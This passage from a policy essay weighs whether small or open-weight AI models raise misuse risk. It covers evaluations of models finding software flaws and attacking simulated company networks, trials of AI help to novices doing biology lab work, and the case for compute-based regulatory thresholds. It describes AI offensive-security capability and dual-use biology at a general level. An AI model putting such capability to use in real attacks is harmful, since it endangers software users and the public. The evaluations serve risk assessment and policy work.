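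Model size doesn't reliably predict performance either. Fort also gave more than 25 models a short piece of harmless code that looks like it has a textbook flaw. GPT-OSS-20b correctly judged it safe, while GPT-OSS-120b and most frontier models of the time wrongly flagged it. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6 was clearly right, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The code comes from a well-known collection that was almost certainly in the training data of large models, so the results are weak evidence that small models are better at this task. But they do show that a model's general ranking is a poor predictor of how it will do on a particular security task.

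### Searching without being told where to look

The main objection to AISLE's test is that Fort had already done the searching, which may be the hardest part of the job, and handed the model one flawed function. AISLE also didn't produce a working attack with any of the models, and Fort says the tests don't show open models going from search to attack on their own.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, measured how much the isolation had helped. It tested five models on the same two flaws, with eight runs each. Three were leading closed models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and two were models that Semgrep counts as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). In one version of the test, the models received the whole file containing the flaw and a plain request to find a vulnerability, close to how Anthropic had used Mythos.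 In the other, they received only the relevant function.

When given the whole file, no model gave a fully correct answer. Models named the right function as the main problem and explained part of what was wrong in two of 40 runs on the FreeBSD flaw and one of 40 on the OpenBSD flaw. When given only the function, all three closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in seven of eight runs. No model identified all three elements of the OpenBSD flaw in more than two of eight runs. Semgrep attributes AISLE's better results to prompts that described the flaws quite precisely.

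Semgrep tested no small models, so its experiment shows that searching was hard for nearly every model available that April, but doesn't show that small models were especially bad at it. Eight runs are also few compared with the roughly one thousand that Anthropic said it took to find the OpenBSD flaw, at a total cost of under $20,000. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs would have a 92% chance of failing all eight, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand. Its user would then have to pick the right answer out of a thousand, so false alarms would again be the obstacle.

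The way people organise the work also matters. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with an open-source coding agent, a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Opus had missed the same flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the procedure, or from how much that procedure revealed about the flaw.

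AISLE answered the objection about searching with a second experiment. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that has a small model examine every file in a codebase and then check its own findings several times. Fort first tried it on the file of about 1,650 lines that contained the known FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-20b detected the flaw in two of three runs and raised no false alarms about it on the repaired code, whereas in the earlier test it had got every run on the repaired code wrong. The extra checking slightly reduced detection but mostly stopped the model from confusing repaired code with flawed code, at least for this flaw. However, Fort reported only false alarms about the known flaw, not how many others the model raised in the same file.

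AISLE then scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Fort used AI coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings more closely, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and accepted a fix, and the security team began investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the test runs cost less than $100 in total.

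This is the best evidence that a weak model can contribute to a whole search, but it has gaps. The FreeBSD scan used GPT-5.4-nano, a small but closed model, so OpenAI could have cut off access. Fort used open models only to re-detect known flaws. The replays left out the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found. Experts also designed the scanner and judged its best results. The small model saved a security firm a lot of tedious reading, but a beginner using it would still lack the judgement to tell which of several hundred warnings were real.

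For some kinds of flaw, small differences in method can reverse the ranking of models. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, a later comparison, reports that an open-weight model beat Mythos at finding a common type of website flaw that lets a user open other people's records. The open-weight model found more of the known flaws, raised proportionally fewer false alarms and cost $4.29 a run. But Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

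### Attacking a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested larger models on both separate parts of the work and the whole of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while eight typically require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

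The whole-task test appears to be the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues used in their risk model. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran most models ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks and did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when it came out seven months before V4-Pro. AISI therefore estimates that the best open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

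The longer lag on the network is what one would expect if small weaknesses multiply over a long task. If a model completes each step with a probability of 98%, and one failure ends the attack, its chance of finishing all 32 steps is

0.98³² ≈ 52%.

At 90% per step, the chance is about 3%. The two models would look similar in a test of single steps. Real models can retry, so the effect is less extreme in practice, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly attributed a later open model's remaining gap less to missing security knowledge than to poor reliability and efficiency over long operations.

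Open models were cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per attempt, at the developers' advertised rates. Only closed models had completed the attack at that point.

AISI acknowledges several limits to the study. The network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker had access to it from the start. AISI also tested on fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the 7-month figure as weaker evidence. Researchers couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. They also didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated them.

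### Kimi K3 and the difference between open and modest

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which AISI tested jointly with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten runs, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3 was therefore further behind the leaders in completed attacks than in average progress, where it got about 60% as far.

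Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared it with Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and the same month the US government ordered the company to bar foreigners from the model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three runs of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos never did. Differences this small could easily be chance, but the results rule out a large advantage for Mythos on these networks. Each success with Kimi cost about $42. Neither model could complete the hardest network, and none of the three networks had human defenders.

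*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) had reported a week earlier that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat that hardest network. The lag has therefore stayed roughly constant while both open-weight and frontier models have improved. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a similar lag for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks.

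The leading open models are still far from modest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 140 times as many as GPT-OSS-20b, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would need 1,400 gigabytes, the combined memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards. Few people own a machine that can run a model this large, but an attacker can rent one, and $42 per success would deter hardly anyone. Renting computers in a data centre is a different threat from the one in the original claim, though, which was about equipment that people can buy and keep at home.

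If models that run on a gaming card trail the frontier in security skills by the one to two years estimated earlier, a model on a home computer would match Opus 4.6's results on the narrow tasks between early 2027 and early 2028. The ability to complete an attack on a whole network would probably come later, because weaker models fall furthest behind on that task.

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

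Outside the laboratory, AI has changed how fast people find software flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number published in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the security company VulnCheck's count as 100,222 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck traces only 442 of the flaws, under half a percent, to Anthropic, so most come from many other people and companies. That fits AISLE's view that useful detection no longer depends on one restricted model, although the count doesn't separate small open models from large hosted ones.

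Attackers had exploited 1,363 of the year's flaws, or about 1.4%, and VulnCheck says this share has stayed stable. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the share was about 1% in July for flaws that AI discovered. Microsoft's October update fixed 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had exploited.

Harm depends on the number of exploited flaws, which doubles if the total doubles and the share exploited stays stable. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery, and Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's figure of almost 100% growth in exploitation. Additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed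 in attacks rose more slowly, by 37%, while published flaws rose 105%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The median time from publication to first exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, so attackers will probably still exploit some of the autumn's flaws.

These statistics come mostly from people who report the flaws they find. A criminal who finds a flaw with a small model at home has good reason not to report it, and even after an attack, investigators can rarely tell which model helped, if any did. The doubling of published flaws is therefore much weaker evidence that modest AI has helped anyone attack than that AI helps people find flaws, for which it is strong evidence. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a run of critical flaws in October, Lambert (2026)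 considered the strain on emergency security teams a sign that the system was working.

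## Biology and chemistry: small specialised models and the limits set by laboratory work

Software flaws can be found and exploited entirely on a computer, but making a biological or chemical weapon also takes laboratory work, with materials and equipment that no model can supply. The harm could be worse than in any of the other cases, especially in biology, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. Even a slight rise in the chance of success could therefore add a great deal of expected harm. However, more obstacles stand between a model's output and the harm than in fraud, drones or hacking.

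Two kinds of modest AI matter here: small specialised models that work on proteins, genes or molecules, and general chatbots that explain and advise.

### A lower line for biological models

Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used these models during the COVID-19 pandemic to study the virus and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Because each model covers a narrow field, it can be useful with far less training compute than a general model needs.

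The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report a model to the government if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* points out that biological systems would therefore get more oversight than general-purpose ones. A later order rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

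The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. The gaming card from the earlier examples, at 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 32 years to reach it. A hundred of them would take about four months, ignoring the time lost exchanging data, and many university departments could afford that. Training the small 8-billion-parameter chatbot described earlier, which is not a frontier model, took seven times as many operations as the biological threshold.

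Even the lower line is a rough guide to danger. One recent model learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. If the formula for language models also holds for DNA, with each letter counted as a token, a model trained on that much data would cross the line once it had more than

10²³ ÷ (6 × 9 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 billion parameters.

A tool trained on a much smaller set of sequences could fall far below the computing threshold and still be more dangerous, because its capabilities depend on which sequences are in that set. NTI's *Risky Business* therefore advises policymakers to consider the amount and kind of training data as well as computing power.

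General models are also starting to do the work of specialised ones. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude has designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests. Claude isn't trained mainly on biological sequences, so only the 10²⁶-operation threshold would have applied to it, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less training compute than that. A general model able to design proteins could therefore have fallen outside both thresholds.

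### An index of biological tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to judge biological tools by what they can do. Their Global Risk Index covers about 1,100 AI-enabled tools from 76 countries, in eight categories such as protein engineering and vaccine design. The researchers rated 57 of the most advanced tools on their capabilities relevant to misuse and on their maturity and availability, then combined each tool's ratings into one score.

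RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29, just over half of the total, needed no immediate action. According to Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the red-rated tools, or 8 of the 13, were fully open source.

That share is less alarming than it sounds because availability was part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to rate red than an equally capable closed one. More tellingly, Chan and colleagues also report no correlation in the index between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was, so developers evidently weren't holding back the more dangerous tools. They also rarely build in protections. Bengio and colleagues cite a separate survey that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

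The argument's first premise is therefore well supported for these tools. The fourth, that present controls miss the danger, also looks plausible. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation on the project, Zakaria (2026) says that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and open data, so restrictions on hardware exports often don't affect them.

The index's ratings are meant to show which tools deserve closer study, but they don't measure uplift. Closer study is difficult because, as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains, it would be too dangerous and costly to have a tool design something harmful and then test whether the design works. The paper recommends regular reviews of the published literature as a first step. Such reviews can find evidence that a tool has a worrying capability, but they can't show how much the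 tool would help someone who meant harm.

### From a prediction to a weapon

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues warned that drug-discovery software could also propose thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. They worked only on a computer and made none of the molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

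Chris Bassil, a medical and doctoral student, gave the main reply in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. Anyone who wants to make a predicted molecule still faces problems such as stability, raw materials and manufacturing, and Bassil argues that hurdles like these partly explain why AI hasn't produced miracle medicines either. The comparison somewhat understates the risk, since a medicine also has to be safe and pass clinical trials, and a poison doesn't. But production is still an obstacle, for biological designs as well as chemical ones. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then proved viable in experiments.

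Bassil's reply is an instance of the bottleneck argument. An attacker needs information, hands-on skill, materials and equipment, and will fail without any one of them. By the formula given earlier, perfecting a stage that has a chance *p* of success multiplies the overall chance by 1/*p*. If an attacker already has an 80% chance of finding the necessary information, a perfect source of information would raise the overall chance by only a quarter. If the chance of doing the practical work correctly is 5%, perfect help with that work could raise it twentyfold. A chatbot that only supplies information is therefore much less worrying than one that can replace an experienced colleague in the laboratory.

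This argument's weak point is its assumption that AI helps at only one stage. An adviser that can answer any question might help a little at all of them. If it made success 1.5 times as likely at each of four stages, the overall chance of success would rise about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). AI might also persuade more people to try. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* allows for this in its six-part risk model, which starts with the number of people who have the resources and the intent, then considers their chances of technical and operational success.

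Only experiments can show whether AI helps with practical work, and there is little such evidence for chemistry. Bengio and colleagues note that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, concludes from expert judgement rather than measurement that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals.

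### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has better evidence, though the early tests asked people only to write plans or answer questions. Chan and colleagues summarise two of them. In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most. In a RAND exercise, language models made no significant difference to how workable the attack plans were. The few studies that included laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

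Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked independently on stand-in tasks requiring the kind of skills a biological attacker would need. The instructions stated only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method and choose the right materials from a stock list. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

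The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, but much better evidence that the practical work is hard, since about 19 in 20 people failed even with a laboratory and materials provided.

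Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the data as a whole most likely reflect a modest benefit.

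The same analysis gives little sign that small gains multiply across stages. The estimated ratio for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, no higher than for a typical single task, although its interval extends to 2.35.

The trial was easier than a real attempt would be in some ways, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain anything, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because they worked four hours a day, couldn't study at home and had no one to help them. A small group with more time might do better, with or without AI.

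### Why tests on a computer give a different answer

The computer-based study mentioned earlier, which came out in the same month, found a far larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and working without it, and 47 people with a technical background did their tasks under one condition or the other. The two studies used models of about the same age:

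| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | laboratory | computer |
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main measure | completing three core tasks | accuracy of answers |
| Result with AI ÷ result without | 0.79 | 4.16 |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The lower interval ends almost exactly where the higher one begins. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, since one is a ratio of accuracies and the other a ratio of completion rates. Still, the bottleneck argument predicts a large gain in answering questions alongside little or no gain in doing the work.

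In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that the novices were equally capable. Comparisons with experts on other benchmarks are limited too. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the leading model scored 43.8%, while specialists answering questions in their own areas averaged 22.1%. But specialists wrote those questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

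The laboratory trial offers some support for this explanation. The AI group thought the models were less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used the models more didn't do measurably better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and watching someone do a procedure may teach it better than reading about it.

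Some researchers think such findings lead people to underrate the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that current models already add to the risk and want benchmarks that test how well a model can guide someone through the elements essential to success. Chan and colleagues describe a similar argument that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how usually gained from experience, is a lower barrier than sceptics suppose. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group completed the easiest core task without a teacher or AI, although experts had expected it to be difficult because it seemed to require tacit knowledge. However, the other two core tasks proved harder than expected.

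The developers' assessments are more cautious than the trial's findings but don't contradict them. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models in 2025. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 after a study in which AI substantially helped people with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. It had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI also called its safeguards precautionary. Novices in the laboratory trial used Opus 4, among other models, without filters, and the trial detected little benefit. But a trial of 153 people is too small to rule out substantial help, and a company can reasonably act on that possibility when deciding whether to release a model.

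### The weakest premise, and how newer models could change it

The second premise, that modest AI substantially helps malicious people, is the weakest in biology and chemistry. A successful attack could be catastrophic and the tools are easy to get, but no published trial has found that AI makes novices much better at the practical work.

All the models in the laboratory trial were at or near the frontier in mid-2025, so its results are out of date for today's frontier but relevant to modest AI. If models that run on a gaming graphics card trail the best ones by one to two years, they will match those in the trial between mid-2026 and mid-2027. The estimated 1.4-fold gain is therefore a fair first guess at what a home computer can offer a novice about now. However, the estimate of the lag comes from general tests, and the lag may be longer for advice on laboratory work.

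Better models could remove some of the obstacles that the participants met. The models often gave wrong technical details on one core task, an error that newer models probably make less often. Models can also now watch through a camera and advise in real time, which might make up for some of the advantage of video over text. Uplift could also grow as people learn to use models better, even if the models stay the same. In the computer study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

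Automation is a more basic challenge to the bottleneck argument, because robots can do work that would otherwise require manual skill. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that helped pay for the laboratory trial, examines the risk from general AI agents that can operate specialised biological tools. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which AI-written instructions successfully ran laboratory robots. The OPCW's advisers expect such systems to spread, though most are still in advanced research laboratories. Automation would replace one bottleneck with another for someone working at home, who would need less skill but more equipment, or access to someone else's. The equipment's owner can refuse access and keep records, and governments can control sales of laboratory equipment, as they already do for some types.

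Neither study tested people with training. A lack of practical skill stopped the novices, but trained people already have much of that skill, so better designs and faster troubleshooting could help them more. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialised design tools are also most useful to people with training.

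Settling the question for novices would take a much bigger trial. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. By the time they published the results, models as capable as the ones they tested would probably run on a gaming card.

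## What a threshold should measure: compute, capability or expected harm

Across the four cases, the harm an AI system could do depended little on the computing power used to train it. Small image models make fake nudes that badly hurt the people shown in them, while the largest models of mid-2025 gave novices in a laboratory little measurable help. Yet laws on advanced AI mostly sort systems by training compute. Whether they should use another measure depends on what the threshold is for.

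*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, for example, face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. For AI, the quantity could describe the developer (number of employees), the resources used to build the model (training compute), the model itself (test results) or its impact (number of users).

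Any such threshold misses some dangerous systems below it and burdens some harmless ones above it. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and that a threshold puts 50 systems under scrutiny, including 4 of the dangerous ones. It misses 6 dangerous systems and burdens 46 harmless ones. A lower threshold that covers 600 systems, 8 of them dangerous, misses only 2 but burdens 592 harmless ones. If scrutiny costs $1 million per system, covering the 550 extra systems costs $550 million. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile only if catching the 4 extra dangerous systems prevents more than $137.5 million in expected harm per system, on average.

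### The compute lines in law

The White House's 2023 executive order contained the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. President Trump revoked the order, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that California, New York and Illinois all use its figure of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, while the European Union's threshold is ten times lower.

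| Rule | Line (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological models) | reports to the government | revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | export controls on the model's weights | withdrawal announced May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | treatment as a "systemic risk", with evaluation and incident monitoring | in force |
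| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | safety framework, transparency and incident reports | in effect since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | similar duties | takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | similar duties, plus yearly outside audits | signed July 2026 |

The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the duties that the three states place on large frontier developers, and the accounting firm KPMG notes the Illinois audits. Other proposals have included criteria besides compute. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A draft law by Chinese scholars listed compute, parameters and scale of use.

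Most of these thresholds trigger only paperwork. A company whose model crosses one without posing any danger has to write reports and perhaps pay an auditor, but it can still sell the model. Only the Diffusion Framework tied export controls to its threshold, so a needless burden there could mean a lost sale or a foreign customer who buys elsewhere. A measure may therefore be too crude for deciding which exports need a licence even if it is accurate enough for deciding who must report.

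### For and against compute

Pistillo and colleagues give six reasons for basing thresholds on compute. Compute roughly tracks a model's performance, and so its potential for harm, and no one can train a model without it. It is an objective number that a developer can estimate before training and that others can check afterwards. Because the most advanced models cost millions of dollars to train, a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

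An advantage of compute is that it can be estimated before training. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can't know a model's test results until it has trained the model, or its effect on the public until people use it. Rules on how a company trains a model therefore can't depend on either. But the sixth reason assumes that the dangerous models are the expensive ones, and a threshold that exempts developers with small budgets also exempts anyone who makes a small but dangerous model.

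Bommasani and colleagues list several other weaknesses of training compute as a measure. Different kinds of model need vastly different amounts of compute, and better algorithms keep reducing those amounts. Training compute also doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it. Developers increasingly improve results by running the finished model for longer on each question, and a count of training operations leaves out that computation. Gupta and Reddie cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, among others, who warns that equating training compute with reasoning ability is a category error.

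Some capable models already fall below every general line in the table. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum discussion, puts the first stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, in its May 2025 version, at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The standard formula agrees. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

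which is a third of the European line and a thirtieth of the American one.

A fixed line also drifts. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then a line meant to catch what 10²⁶ operations could achieve in October 2023 would now, just over three years later, have to stand at about

10²⁶ ÷ 6³·¹ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations.

That is less than the 7 × 10²³ needed to train the 8-billion-parameter laptop model. The true figure is probably higher, since small training runs may gain less than the average. Rising budgets also push more models over any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator that leaves its threshold unchanged will have more models to review each year, while the models just below the threshold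 become more capable.

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds both see a role for them as a first screen. Pistillo and colleagues call a compute threshold a filter that should trigger further scrutiny, and want a way to update it. Bommasani and colleagues say that compute should never be the only criterion and works best as an easy-to-apply first screen. For modest AI, though, a first screen has the same flaw as a final test, because models below the threshold never get the closer examination. The EU AI Act partly fixes this by letting regulators also consider a model's benchmark results, its training data or its reach, such as having 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to models below the threshold. But these provisions cover general-purpose models, so they wouldn't catch a program that only recognises vehicles.

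### The argument of "The LLM Mirage"

Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds but base them on tests of what AI can do. They start from the premise that officials used compute as a proxy for danger because it is easy to count. The 2023 order fits this description, since its stated justification was the risk of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but it covered models based on the number of operations.

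They also hold that, because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, its thresholds were easy to bargain away. When the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Framework, it cited the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy but didn't discuss particular misuses. In December 2025 the government allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. These events show that the policy was unstable, but it's doubtful that defining the harm would have made it stable, because a government can understand a danger and still decide that the sales are worth more.

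The third premise is that measuring compute misses much of the danger. One piece of evidence is that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. This shows that the rules allowed chips capable of training strong models, but not that compute is unimportant. Training R1 required 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the gaming card from the earlier examples about a thousand years.

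Their other evidence, small models in weapons, is more relevant, and they support it with an argument about costs. In a long war, the side that can destroy expensive equipment cheaply has an advantage. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target one time in five, so that each hit costs $2,500. A small, non-frontier model that raises the rate to two in five halves the cost to $1,250, and the enemy still has to replace a vehicle worth a thousand times as much. Because this argument is about war between states, which is also the concern of most export controls, it supports a change in export policy better than it supports the claim that modest AI makes criminals or small terrorist groups much more dangerous.

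#### Defining weaponisation

Gupta and Reddie propose defining AI weaponisation by intent or demonstrated capability instead of compute. An AI system counts as weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to cause such harm, whatever its maker intended. It also counts if it gives one side a decisive advantage in a conflict, or if it materially contributes to any of these effects by reducing the skill, time or resources an attacker needs.

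The approach comes from the law of armed conflict, which judges weapons largely by their effects and use. A 1977 treaty added to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The analogy is limited because a state reviewing its own weapon knows what the weapon is for, while an export official looking at a general-purpose program usually doesn't know what its buyers will do with it.

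Parts of the definition are very broad. Under psychological harm, Gupta and Reddie include systems that can imitate official communications on a scale designed to incite violence or disrupt civic life. Almost any language model that runs on a laptop can write a convincing official notice, and a program can send it any number of times. Since capability alone is enough, a large share of ordinary chatbots would arguably qualify. The clause about saving an attacker time also lacks a baseline, such as the time a search engine already saves, so there is no way to tell how much of the saving is new.

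The definition can also be too narrow. To protect legitimate research, it leaves out systems that would need substantial retraining before they could do harm, such as a crop-monitoring model that someone would have to adapt to find military targets. But such adaptation can be easy. Gupta and colleagues themselves needed only a few hundred pictures to turn an open-source model into their detector of warship parts. Counting this as substantial retraining would exclude the model that made the detector possible, while counting it as trivial would bring most image-recognition software under the definition. And because retraining keeps getting easier, a model that the definition now excludes could later be covered without having changed.

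#### Benchmarks that set the lines

To apply the definition, Gupta and Reddie propose "live" benchmarks, tests that evaluators keep running and updating. Each would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. In cybersecurity, for instance, evaluators would measure how often and how fast a system produces a working attack in an isolated environment. For target recognition, they would measure accuracy when the camera image is poor. These tests are more demanding than an exam such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which mainly tests whether a model knows dangerous facts.

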